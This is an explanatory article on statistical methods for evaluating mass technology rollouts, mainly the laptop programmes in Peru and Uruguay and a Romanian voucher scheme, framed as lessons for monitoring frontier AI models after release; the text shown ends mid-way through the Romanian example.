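# Measuring sudden mass adoption of technology: what school laptops, pandemic remote learning and national AI rollouts teach about monitoring frontier models

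## Why it is hard to measure a technology that everyone gets at once

Governments and companies sometimes give a technology to a whole population before anyone has measured its effects. Education has several well-studied cases. From the mid-2000s a number of countries, including Peru, bought laptops for their schoolchildren. In the spring of 2020 school systems moved lessons online within weeks because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 students have taken up AI chatbots on their own, and some governments now supply AI tools to schools. Economists and education researchers study the consequences using impact evaluation, a branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or programme.

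Comparison methods need people who have the tool and similar people who do not. When everybody adopts it within weeks, the second group disappears. Other things also change in the same weeks, such as exams, teaching hours or family incomes, and their effects are hard to separate from the tool's.

### The missing comparison

The effect of a tool on a student is the difference between her test score with it and the score she would have had, at the same moment, without it. The second score is the counterfactual. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for officials who commission evaluations, writes the effect as

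α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome, P = 1 means that the person took part in the programme, P = 0 means that she did not, and α is the effect. Nobody can observe both terms for one person, so researchers estimate the second from a comparison group. The handbook sets three conditions for a good one. The two groups must be alike on average before the programme touches either, they must respond to it in the same way, and no other intervention may reach one group and miss the other.

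Two shortcuts ignore these conditions, and the handbook shows how they can mislead with an invented health insurance scheme, for which one survey yields three different estimates. The government will extend the scheme nationwide only if it cuts poor households' yearly health spending by at least $9 a person. Spending among enrolled households fell from $14.40 to $7.80, so a before-and-after comparison gives a drop of $6.60, too little to extend the scheme. Households that declined to enroll spent $21.80, about $14 more than enrolled ones, so a comparison of the two groups would justify extending it. Adjusting for wealth, family size and other recorded traits reduces that difference to $9.40, just above the threshold.

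The before-and-after figure combines the scheme's effect with the effects of everything else that happened in those two years. Comparing users with non-users introduces selection bias, because people who sign up differ from people who do not in ways that would affect their spending even without the scheme. Researchers who study mass adoption are tempted to use both methods because the only comparisons left are often the previous year's results and a few unusual people who did not adopt the technology.

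Education researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations (SD), the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores normally spread around their average:

SD effect = difference in average scores ÷ standard deviation of scores

If a test has a standard deviation (SD) of 100 points, a gain of 10 points is an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. Measuring effects in SDs puts different tests on one scale, but two studies can report different effects for the same gain. Among students in selective schools whose scores spread only half as widely, the same 10 points is an effect of 0.2 SD.

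### Offers and use

The best way to build a comparison group is a lottery. If chance decides which schools get a tool first, as it did in Peru's laptop programme, the winning and losing schools differ only by luck. But some schools or students that win may not use the tool. Researchers therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the technology, whether or not anyone uses it. A minister deciding whether to buy tablets for a country wants this number, because some of those tablets will go unused too.

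A parent may care more about what happens to a child who really uses the thing. The effect on users is

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the tool in the offered group − share using it in the comparison group)

*Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case from the research centre J-PAL, shows how to estimate a programme's effect when some of the comparison group also receives it. A lottery assigned 80 villages to a toilet-building campaign and 80 to a comparison group. Only 66% of the first group received the campaign, and 13.8% of the comparison villages got it anyway, largely because district governments changed their target communities after the draw. In the case's made-up outcome data, 79% of households in the first group own a toilet at the end, compared with 60% in the second. The intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, is therefore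 19 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference in take-up, 0.522, gives an effect of receiving the campaign of about 36 points.

That division is valid only if the offer affects outcomes solely through use of the tool. If schools that receive laptops also receive extra teacher training, and the training raises scores even where the laptops stay shut, the formula would count that gain as an effect of the laptops. The offer must also not discourage anyone from using the tool. The result applies only to people whose behaviour the offer changed, not to those who would have used the tool regardless or those who never would.

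This last problem is severe with a free chatbot. Suppose an experiment offers students a chatbot account and raises use from 85% to 90%. The estimated effect of using the chatbot is then the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.05. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.01 SD becomes 0.2 SD, and any error in it also grows twentyfold.

Some comparison villages received the campaign anyway. This is called control-group contamination, and it shrinks the measured difference between the groups. In the Indonesian example, with an effect on users of 36 points and take-up of 66% in the offered group, the intention-to-treat effect would be 24 points if no comparison village had the campaign and about 6 if half of them did. The campaign works equally well in both cases, but a reader who sees only the 6 might conclude that it hardly works.

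Spillovers, in which a treatment affects people who did not receive it, are related to contamination but harder to count. J-PAL points out that when a mother vaccinates her child, the neighbours' unvaccinated children also fall ill less often. Similarly, a student without a chatbot can copy from a classmate who has one, or have a teacher who has rewritten all the homework because of chatbots.

People missing from the data also distort results. In the J-PAL example, if half of the households without toilets in the campaign villages refuse the final survey, the apparent effect rises from 19 points to 28, even though the number of toilets hasn't changed. Tests given after a disrupted school year have the same problem, since the students who miss them are rarely a random sample.

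### Comparing changes instead of levels

Most mass rollouts come without a lottery. The usual fallback is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Here is an invented case. A country's northern region gives every student a laptop and its southern region does not.

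| Average maths score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (laptops) | 500 | 504 | +4 |
| South (no laptops) | 480 | 490 | +10 |

Scores in the north rose by 4 points after the laptops came, while scores in the south rose by 10 points without laptops. The estimated effect of the laptops is therefore 4 − 10 = −6 points, or −0.06 SD if the standard deviation is 100. The north's gain and its remaining 14-point lead over the south could each make the laptops look successful.

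The estimate rests on the parallel trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology. In the example, this means the north would have reached 510 without it. The method is popular because the regions can start from different levels and shocks that hit both equally cancel out. A shock that hits only one region, such as a teachers' strike in the north, biases the estimate.

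No one can test parallel trends directly, because no one can observe how the treated group would have done without the treatment. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" and recommends indirect checks, such as whether the groups differ in things that drive the outcome, like poverty. Another common check is whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. The paper also stresses that people usually have reasons for choosing who gets the treatment. If the north bought laptops because its scores had just dipped, a natural rebound would look like a laptop effect. The choice of scale matters too, since two regions whose scores move in parallel in points may not do so in percentages.

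Two further assumptions get less attention. The first is that people do not change their behaviour before the technology arrives, since otherwise the "before" figures already contain part of the effect. The second is that there are no spillovers, meaning that one group's technology does not affect the other group's results. Baker and colleagues note that when the second assumption fails, there are in effect many treatments and many counterfactuals. It seems likely to fail for a tool that changes what employers expect or how examiners set papers across a whole country.

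When a change reaches every region at once, researchers can use an earlier cohort as the comparison group. They take the progress students made over the affected year and subtract the progress that students in the same grade made over the same months of a normal year. Studies of the pandemic's school closures often use this method, and many report the result as learning loss, meaning how far students' achievement fell below that of earlier cohorts in the same grade. The term does not imply that students forgot things they once knew. The method assumes parallel trends, which here means that the year would have been ordinary without the closures. The pandemic would have disrupted the year anyway, so the estimate combines the effects of remote lessons with those of illness and lost family income.

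### When no untreated group is left

A government that cannot refuse anyone a technology can still decide who gets it first. In a staggered rollout, later groups serve as a comparison for earlier ones. Baker and colleagues use the example of the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Twenty-two states widened eligibility in 2014, others followed in stages up to 2023, and ten had not done so by 2024. If the starting dates are random, the comparison is valid without assuming parallel trends. Athey and Imbens (2018) prove in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that the standard estimator then gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects.

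The comparison works only while at least one region is still waiting for the technology. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), a paper on the statistics of staggered designs, gives an example with three regions and four periods. The regions start one at a time, in periods two, three and four. In period two, the first region has two others to compare itself with. In period three, only the third region is left for comparison. By period four every region has started, so nobody can estimate any effect for that period.

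Using regions that started early as the comparison for regions that started late distorts the result if the effect on the early regions is still growing or fading. Baker and colleagues warn that older regression methods that silently make this comparison can even get the sign of the effect wrong. They recommend estimating each clean two-group, two-period comparison separately and then averaging the results. Even so, a rollout that finishes in three months allows only three months of comparison, while most people want to know a classroom tool's effect over years.

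A dose-response comparison doesn't need an untreated group, because researchers compare people or places that got more of the technology with those that got less. The economist David Card used this approach to study a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied to every state but mattered most where many teenagers earned less than the new minimum. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of use.

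*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows why comparing heavy and light users can mislead. Suppose that scores rise by 6 points where students use an app for three hours a week and by 2 points where they use it for one hour, and that neither group's scores would have changed without it. The 4-point gap may overstate the effect of the two extra hours. If the three-hour schools have better teachers, their students might have gained 5 points from a single hour. The extra hours would then have added only 1 point, and the other 3 would reflect differences between the schools. Treating the whole gap as the effect of extra use assumes that heavy users would have gained as much from light use as the light users did. The paper calls this assumption "strong" parallel trends. The usual check on earlier years cannot detect its failure,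 because nobody had the app then. A dose-response comparison also misses effects that reach everyone equally. For example, if all universities drop take-home essays because of chatbots, light and heavy users lose them alike.

Contamination is a worse problem here, because the comparison group's use often rises during the study. The standard correction, which resembles the formula for the effect on users, divides the difference-in-differences in scores by the difference-in-differences in use. According to *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015), if the comparison group's use changes over the period, this method is valid only if the people who take up the tool in each group benefit from it equally. If the comparison group's use holds steady, researchers can use other estimators that don't need this assumption, but use of a fast-spreading consumer product does not hold steady.

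### Access, use, performance and learning

All of these methods need an outcome to measure, and discussions of school technology often confuse four of them. Access means that a student has the device or the account, which a ministry can count from delivery records. Use covers whether she opens it, for how long and for what, which a software company can read from its logs. Assisted performance is the quality of the work she produces with the tool. Coursework marks measure this, often without the teacher knowing how much help she had. Learning is what she can do later without the tool, and only a test taken without it, preferably after some delay, measures that.

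The last distinction predates chatbots. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects "with" a technology, which appear while a person is using it, from effects "of" it, which remain when she works without it. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, apply the idea to current tools. They define learning as a lasting change that a person can carry to new tasks unaided. Their example of performance without learning is a student who crams the night before an exam, does well and cannot use the material afterwards. They criticize researchers for confusing the two. One review of 69 studies, for example, set out to examine "student learning" but reported "academic performance". They recommend testing retention after a delay and transfer to unfamiliar problems. The OECD (2026), which runs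 the PISA school tests, makes the same distinction in its *Digital Education Outlook*.

Assisted performance can still matter. Salomon and colleagues left open whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together, and someone who will always have the tool at work may reasonably care more about what they can do with it. But performance with and without the tool can move in opposite directions, so evidence on one cannot replace evidence on the other.

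### From laptops to frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build chatbots and other products on these models and can give all their users a new one on the same day, so each release is a small case of mass adoption. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence, after the release, on how people use an AI system and what effects it has. Tracking use is mostly a matter of keeping records, but identifying effects requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The World Bank handbook makes the same distinction for ordinary programmes. In its example of a school meal scheme, enrolment records let managers see whether more children attend, but they do not usually settle whether the meals are the reason.

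Several education policy specialists have drawn lessons for AI from earlier school technology. In *Will AI in education succeed?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Olsen and Thomas (2026) argue that governments justified national rollouts of past technology by the number of devices delivered or users reached, with little evidence of learning, and that AI rollouts are getting ahead of the evidence in the same way. In the World Bank's *Two visions for EdTech*, Frank van Cappelle of UNICEF and Cristóbal Cobo of the World Bank look back at One Laptop per Child, the project behind Peru's laptops, and conclude that access to devices was never enough and that access to AI will not be either.

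The obvious objection to comparing laptops, emergency schooling and chatbots is that they are different things. Ministries buy laptops, and what a laptop does for a child depends on the software and the teaching around it. Emergency schooling took the classroom away, which no laptop programme set out to do, and a chatbot can do the homework. Even Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI*, which opens by remarking that "we've been down this road before", allows that AI may be "categorically different" from earlier digital revolutions.

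The objection is right about effects. The effect of laptops on maths scores in one country is poor evidence for what a chatbot will do to essay writing in another. Measurement problems carry over much better, because a comparison group that disappears or is contaminated causes the same trouble with any tool.

Chatbots differ from laptops in how they reach schools. An essay in the education magazine Kappan calls them "arrival technologies", which come into schools without planning, as opposed to technologies that schools adopt. Justin Reich, who has long studied how schools take up technology, told Boryga in *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* that almost everything else in schools came through procurement, and that no middle schooler ever brought in a smart board. Procurement records show which school got what and when, so researchers who study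 laptops can use them to build comparison groups. No such records exist for a chatbot that students open on their own phones.

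## One Laptop per Child in Peru: a randomized rollout followed for ten years

Before Peru's government supplied laptops to a large group of poor rural schools in 2009, economists working with the education ministry held a lottery to decide which schools would take part. Some of these economists then used records up to 2019 to follow the schools and their students. They produced the first experimental evidence on the long-run effects of a one-to-one programme, which gives every student a personal laptop or tablet.

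### What the project promised and what Peru delivered

One Laptop per Child began at the MIT Media Lab, where a team in 2005 announced the XO, a sturdy, low-power laptop for children in poor regions, at a price of $100. The project's foundation wanted children aged 6 to 12 to own the machines, every child and teacher to have one, the laptops to connect to each other or to the internet, and the software to be free and open source. Its mission statement referred to "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning". In *Technology and Child Development* (2012), the first large randomized study of the project, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues point out that the foundation gave governments little guidance on how to fit the laptops into lessons or what teachers should do with them.

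Governments ended up paying about $200 a laptop. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country (Uruguay came second with 585,000), so the machines alone cost roughly $180 million. One laptop cost nearly half of the $438 or so that Peru spent on each primary school pupil in 2008. Each laptop came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, puzzles and music programs. Almost none of the schools in the experiment had internet. The government had at first favoured schools with electricity and internet, but it dropped the internet condition because most of the remaining poor schools had no connection.

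National policy allowed children to take the laptops home, but the government would not replace a machine that broke badly or disappeared. Some principals therefore kept the laptops at school, and some parents refused them for fear of having to pay. Only about 40% of the children Cristia and colleagues studied had taken their laptops home in the week before the survey.

### How 956 schools became 531

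The draw covered 956 public rural schools in the poorest districts of each region. The researchers grouped them by region, size and share of over-age pupils, then drew lots within each group to assign 567 schools to the programme and 389 to the comparison group.

*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) uses 531 of these schools, 296 in the programme and 235 for comparison. It leaves out the 105 schools with a single teacher, which had no comparison group because the government had decided to give them all laptops whatever the result of the draw. It also leaves out the 320 schools in the 15-month study, because the government chose to supply that study's comparison schools after it ended in 2011.

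Because some comparison schools received laptops early, the researchers removed whole lottery groups, winners and losers together, so that only chance determined which of the remaining schools had won. Removing only the early recipients might have left comparison schools that were more remote than the winners. In 2008 the remaining winners and losers both had about two computers per 100 students and similar rates of pupils moving up a grade.

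The ten-year study was possible partly because Cristia and colleagues could afford to survey schools in only eight regions, and the schools they did not survey kept their comparison group.

### The first fifteen months

Cristia and colleagues tested children in October and November 2010, about 15 months after most of the laptops arrived. Programme schools had 1.18 computers per student and comparison schools 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of children in programme schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the comparison schools. The figures for home use were 42% and 4%.

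The researchers also copied the logs stored on the laptops. Almost half of the children had started four or more sessions in the previous week, while 15% had not used the laptop at all. An average session lasted about 40 minutes. Standard programs such as the word processor, browser and calculator made up about 45% of the applications the children opened, games 18% and music 14%. None of this software followed the maths or language curriculum.

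The average score in maths and language rose by 0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.055. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. Researchers usually treat effects within about two standard errors of the estimate as compatible with the data, which here means about −0.11 to +0.11 SD. Attendance, homework time and reading habits did not change either, although the e-books reached homes where few families owned more than five books.

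Children in programme schools did better on three tests of general cognitive skill, which asked them to complete visual patterns, write as many words as possible beginning with one letter, and match symbols to digits quickly. The gains ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 SD, or about five months of normal progress, but were barely distinguishable from chance. The journal version, *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017), calls this evidence "inconclusive".

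Fifteen months may be too short for a fair test. Teachers might need years to learn how to use laptops, and a child's early contact with computers might help only in secondary school. Cueto and colleagues examined both possibilities.

### Ten years of test scores

The school-level results come from the national exam that Peru gave to second graders every year until 2016. These children had spent only about two years in the programme when they sat the exam, so comparing one year's second graders with the next shows whether schools got better at using the laptops, but not how ten years with a laptop affects a child.

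| Year of exam | Effect on maths (SD) | Effect on reading (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 2010 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| 2011 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2012 | +0.04 | −0.00 |
| 2013 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 2014 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2015 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 2016 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| All years | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The yearly estimates vary because each has a standard error of around 0.1, and they show no upward trend. Over all eight years, the estimated effect on maths is −0.044 SD with a standard error of 0.049, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to +0.05. Cueto and colleagues rule out gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading.

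Economists call such a result a precisely estimated null, as distinct from one that merely fails to reach statistical significance. One earlier study of school technology, for example, estimated a maths gain of 0.069 SD with a standard error of 0.056. That estimate was consistent with no gain, but also with a gain of 0.18 SD, which would be well worth paying for. The Peruvian estimate rules out a gain of that size.

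The range includes larger harms than benefits, down to −0.14 SD in maths. But the schools that won laptops were behind the others in maths before any laptop arrived, by 0.055 SD in 2007 and 0.070 SD in 2008. Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and they are about as large as the gap afterwards. Subtracting them would make the estimated effect slightly positive and raise the upper limit of 0.05 somewhat, so the negative estimate is weak evidence that laptops lowered scores.

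The exam was meant for schools with at least five second graders, and the number of schools in the experiment that took it fell from 380 in 2012 to 220 in 2016. Programme and comparison schools were equally likely to take it, so the comparison remains fair, but the later results provide little evidence about the smallest schools.

Cueto and colleagues matched individual second graders to their later exam results and found no significant effect in eighth grade, where the estimates were +0.03 SD in maths and −0.01 SD in reading. They could match only 48% of children to an eighth-grade result, and the rate was similar in both groups.

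### When the comparison schools got laptops too

From 2011 the government sent some XO laptops to the comparison schools, because it wanted other rural schools to have technology too. This contamination of the comparison group looks mild by some counts and total by others.

| Year | XO laptops per student, comparison schools | Extra XO laptops per student, programme schools | Comparison schools with at least one XO |
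|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1% |
| 2011 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 55% |
| 2013 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 82% |
| 2016 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 81% |

By 2013 programme schools were no more likely than comparison schools to own at least one XO laptop, but they still had about one per student, while comparison schools had one for every four students. A researcher who recorded only whether a school had laptops would have missed this difference.

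The formula for the effect on users can roughly correct for contamination. Between 2009 and 2016, programme schools had on average about 0.87 more laptops per student than control schools. Dividing the 0.05 SD ceiling in maths by 0.87 gives 0.06 SD for a full laptop per student, so contamination on this scale barely changes the conclusion. By 2019 the gap had shrunk to 0.59, and dividing by that would have raised any ceiling by 70%.

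This correction assumes that every extra laptop has the same effect. If a few shared machines already provide most of the benefit, the comparison after 2011 mostly measures what the rest add. The 2009 and 2010 exams avoid this problem because comparison schools had almost no laptops then. The estimates from those exams are all negative, but each year's results are imprecise on their own, and the 2009 maths result is compatible with a gain of about 0.14 SD. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a later brief, reports that all its findings hold for the older cohorts and earlier years, when the difference in access was larger. It adds that laptops in programme schools also became scarcer from 2014, as some broke or went missing.

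### What teachers and children did with the laptops

In November 2013 Cueto and colleagues surveyed 70 programme schools and 70 comparison schools. The programme had promised each teacher a 40-hour course, but only about 63% of teachers in programme schools reported any training on the XO, compared with 28% in comparison schools. Teachers in programme schools scored no better than those in comparison schools on tests of skill with the XO, ordinary computers or the internet.

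Teachers in programme schools did not use computers much more in class, either. They reported 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours in comparison schools, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for reading and writing lessons was 0.4 hours. In comparison schools, 57% of children had used a computer at school for academic purposes in the previous week. The share was 10 percentage points higher in programme schools, which could also be due to chance. The programme raised use for entertainment by 14 points, with most of the increase coming from poorer children.

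These figures make contamination look more serious than the laptop counts do. In 2010 Cristia and colleagues had found a 56-point gap in computer use at school. If laptops help only through schoolwork, and if the 10-point gap of 2013 had held throughout, the 0.05 SD ceiling would become 0.5 SD for the children whose use the programme changed, which would rule out almost nothing. The ten-year result is therefore a precise estimate of the effect of giving schools one laptop per child, as Peru did, but not of the effect of using a computer for schoolwork. The 15-month study is more informative about the effect of computer use, because dividing its 0.11 SD ceiling by the 56-point gap gives about 0.2 SD.

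Children in programme schools did learn to use the laptops, scoring 0.41 SD higher on a test of XO skills. Their gain on ordinary computers was 0.17 SD, barely distinguishable from chance, and they showed no clear gain in internet skills. A separate trial in Lima, reported in *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), gave primary school children about 1,000 XO laptops to use at home. These children scored about 0.8 SD higher on XO skills but showed no gain in school achievement or on the visual pattern test, and their teachers reported that they made less effort.

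The null result for cognitive skills is inconclusive. Cueto and colleagues combined the same three kinds of test as the 15-month study into one index and found a gain of 0.136 SD, with a standard error of 0.093. They report no significant effect, and they told policymakers in a 2026 brief that the programme did not improve cognitive skills. But the estimate is as large as the gains of 2010, and the survey, with only 140 schools, was too small to rule out effects anywhere from −0.05 to +0.32 SD.

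### Finishing school on time, and the trouble with testing many outcomes

The clearest sign of harm comes from school records. Each year, 86.9% of primary pupils in comparison schools moved up to the next grade, and the share in programme schools was 1.0 percentage point lower. The gap was largest in third and fourth grade. Teachers decide who repeats a year, so this outcome reflects their judgement of a child's work as well as what the child knows.

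From 2012, a national enrolment system also recorded each student's school, grade and, later, any application to university. This allowed Cueto and colleagues to follow children who had attended any of the 531 schools.

| Outcome | Comparison schools | Effect (points) | Standard error | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished primary school on time | 69.6% | −2.2 | 1.1 | 0.134 |
| Finished primary at most a year late | 86.2% | −1.8 | 0.9 | 0.134 |
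| Finished primary at all | 95.7% | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.314 |
| Finished secondary school on time | 66.4% | −3.1 | 1.6 | 0.134 |
| Finished secondary at most a year late | 71.0% | −1.4 | 1.8 | 0.292 |
| Applied to university on time | 16.8% | −2.3 | 1.3 | 0.134 |
| Enrolled in university on time | 6.0% | −1.1 | 0.8 | 0.158 |

Taken alone, the first two effects are each statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which means that if laptops made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero less than one time in twenty. But the researchers tested seven outcomes. If laptops affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

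The q-values in the last column correct for this. They control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results researchers declare real. Counting a result with a q-value of 0.134 as real means accepting a false discovery rate of about 13%.

The simplest version of the calculation starts from each outcome's p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there is no effect. Researchers rank the outcomes from the smallest p-value to the largest, then multiply each p-value by the number of outcomes and divide by its rank. Finishing secondary school on time has a p-value of about 0.05 and ranks third of seven, so it gets 0.05 × 7 ÷ 3, or roughly 0.12. If an outcome with a larger p-value ends up with a smaller figure, the outcomes ranked ahead of it take that figure too. Cueto and colleagues used a refined version, which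 gives 0.134 for each of the four strongest results, so none of them meets even the looser 10% standard.

The researchers changed how they presented these figures over two years. In the abstract of their 2024 working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, they wrote that treated students had lower on-time completion of primary and secondary school, and the summary on the paper's Inter-American Development Bank page describes the effects as "negative and significant". In the body of the paper, however, they advised caution because of the q-values. A February 2025 policy brief, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues), omits that caution and lists lower on-time completion among its main findings.

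Two months later, VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) averaged all the exams into one measure and all the school records into a second, years of completed schooling. Testing two outcomes is much less likely to produce a false alarm than testing more than a dozen. Both effects were negative and neither was significant. The drop in children moving up a grade was just significant at the 10% level after correction. The abstract of the later journal article, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effects on primary or secondary completion and "some evidence" of slower grade progression.

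The estimated drop in on-time primary completion hardly changed, from 2.2 percentage points in 2024 to 2.1 in the 2026 brief, which describes the estimate as too imprecise to rule out no effect. Readers would conclude from the policy brief that laptops delayed children, and from the journal abstract that they made no difference. The figures support a position between these, that laptops did not help children finish school sooner and may have delayed about two in every hundred.

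### Could the gains be slow?

The best argument that short studies miss real benefits also comes from Peru. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone (2021) studied a national programme that connected public primary schools to the internet in different years. They used scores from the same second-grade exam for about 2.3 million children in some 23,300 schools between 2007 and 2016.

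The internet connections were not assigned at random, so the researchers used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences. It lines schools up by the year each was connected and compares the change in their scores with the change at schools still unconnected. The gain was 0.028 SD in maths and 0.018 SD in reading in the first year, 0.111 and 0.063 SD after five years, and 0.143 and 0.078 SD beyond that. These are gains for schools rather than individual pupils, because each exam tested a new group of second graders.

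Kho and colleagues suggest that schools needed time to adapt. By the fifth year after connection, schools were 30% more likely to have a teacher with computer training. The first-year effect is also too small for ordinary trials to have detected. The trials of school computers that Kho and colleagues review involved 13 to 318 schools and reported effects of 0.05 to 0.11 SD, none distinguishable from zero. In the journal version, *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (2023), Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho write that "short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions".

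Their result depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which they tested in several ways. Scores were roughly flat in the years before connection. When they randomly shuffled the connection dates among schools 500 times, the gains disappeared. A newer estimator that doesn't compare schools connected later with those connected earlier gave similar figures. Extra computers, which often arrived with the connection, explained less than 1% of the gains.

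The maths result is still less secure than the reading result. In one model, maths scores were already rising by 0.008 SD a year before connection, though this rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If it had continued, it would account for 0.04 to 0.05 SD of the 0.111 SD gain. Reading scores showed no such rise. Among schools with results for every year, the yearly gains were similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

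The laptop trial would have detected slow gains of this kind. If the laptop schools had followed the same path in maths as the connected schools, their average gain over the eight exams would have been between 0.07 and 0.08 SD, or between 0.06 and 0.07 after allowing for the laptops that reached the comparison schools. Cueto and colleagues can rule out gains as small as 0.05 SD. They could have missed an effect that stayed near zero for five years and appeared only at the end, because the later exams covered the fewest schools.

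Cueto and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast. The internet may give teachers and children something that an offline laptop cannot, and the studies differ in their schools and methods. The national internet programme required schools to have electricity and a secure computer lab and gave priority to larger schools, whereas the laptop lottery covered small schools in the poorest districts. A trial of free home internet in Lima found no significant effect on test scores after nine months, which is consistent with either slow gains or none. The laptop lottery cannot show whether a connection would have made the difference, because by 2019 fewer than one in five comparison schools had internet, and programme schools were no more likely to have it.

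## Laptop programmes in Uruguay, Romania, Catalonia, Sweden and the United States

Uruguay bought the same XO laptops as Peru, but it also put wireless internet in its schools. Its programme, Plan Ceibal, began in 2007, and by October 2009 every pupil and teacher in the country's public primary schools had a laptop. Uruguay did not use a lottery to decide who got laptops first. Romania, Catalonia, Sweden and Mooresville, North Carolina, did not use lotteries either, so researchers had to base their comparison groups on how the authorities distributed the laptops.

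### Uruguay: comparing early and late recipients

Plan Ceibal started in the province of Florida at the end of 2007, spread through most of the country in 2008 and reached the capital, Montevideo, and neighbouring Canelones in 2009. By the end of the rollout every primary pupil had a laptop, but some had owned theirs for almost two years and others for less than a month. In *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014) used this difference to test whether pupils who had owned a laptop for longer made more progress in maths. They compared the results of 2,080 pupils in 90 schools who had sat one test in October 2006 and another in October 2009.

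Assuming parallel trends, de Melo and colleagues estimated that a year with a laptop raised maths scores by 0.16 SD (standard error 0.06), and they found no clear gain in reading. But most of the pupils with long exposure lived outside Montevideo, so anything that slowed progress in the capital would look like a benefit of the laptops. When they allowed Montevideo its own trend, the maths estimate fell to 0.04 SD (standard error 0.09).

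They concluded that the programme had no effect, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. An estimate of 0.04 with that standard error is compatible with effects from about −0.14 to +0.22 SD, a range that includes the original 0.16. When they left out Montevideo, the estimate for individual pupils stayed at 0.15 and lost its statistical significance only because the smaller sample was less precise. When they averaged scores by school for the same provinces, the estimate was −0.02.

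The evidence that the capital was on a different path is also indirect. Between 2005 and 2007, the share of teachers with less than five years' experience fell by 5 percentage points more in Montevideo than elsewhere. A more experienced teaching staff should have helped the capital's pupils, which would have made the laptops look worse.

Comparing pupils in the same school would be the best way to remove the effect of regional trends. Some pupils were absent on delivery day and got their laptops later, but these delays account for only about 2% of the variation in the dates pupils received them. The resulting maths estimate has a standard error of 0.35 SD, too large to distinguish a large loss from a large gain.

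*Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2018) examines how long children stayed in school. The programme gave laptops only to students who had not finished middle school when it reached their province. Using household surveys from 2001 to 2017, Yanguas fitted a trend to the schooling of each province's older cohorts, measured at about age 19, and checked whether the first cohorts with laptops departed from it. This method, called an interrupted time series, assumes that the old trend would have continued without the laptops, so it fails if something else affected the same cohorts' schooling.

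The laptops added an estimated 0.07 years of schooling, or about three weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.35 years, or −0.10 to +0.15 SD. Yanguas checked whether a mild recession in 2016, when the first fully exposed cohort was 19, had affected the estimate. The estimate hardly changed when she adjusted for local incomes or counted only the schooling that students normally finish by 17.

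Many of these families already had a home computer. In 2011 the programme raised the share of exposed young people with any computer at home by only about 17 percentage points. If the laptops worked only by putting a computer in homes that lacked one, the upper limit of 0.15 SD would become almost 0.9 SD for those homes. As in Peru, the estimate is informative about the policy but leaves open a large effect from a child's first computer.

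### Romania: families on either side of a cutoff

Romania's Euro 200 programme ranked low-income families by income and gave the poorest vouchers towards a home computer. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared families just below the income cutoff with families just above it. Comparing all the families that received vouchers with all those that did not would have been misleading, because poorer children tend to get lower grades anyway.

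This method is called regression discontinuity. A family one unit of income below the cutoff is nearly the same as a family one unit above it, except that it has a voucher. Researchers plot the outcome against income, fit a line on each side and measure the gap where the two lines meet the cutoff:

effect of the voucher = average outcome just below the cutoff − average outcome just above it

Suppose children just below the cutoff have an average grade of 7.2 and children just above it 7.4. In this invented example, the effect of winning a voucher is −0.2. Dividing that by the gap in computer ownership between the two groups gives the effect of owning a computer.

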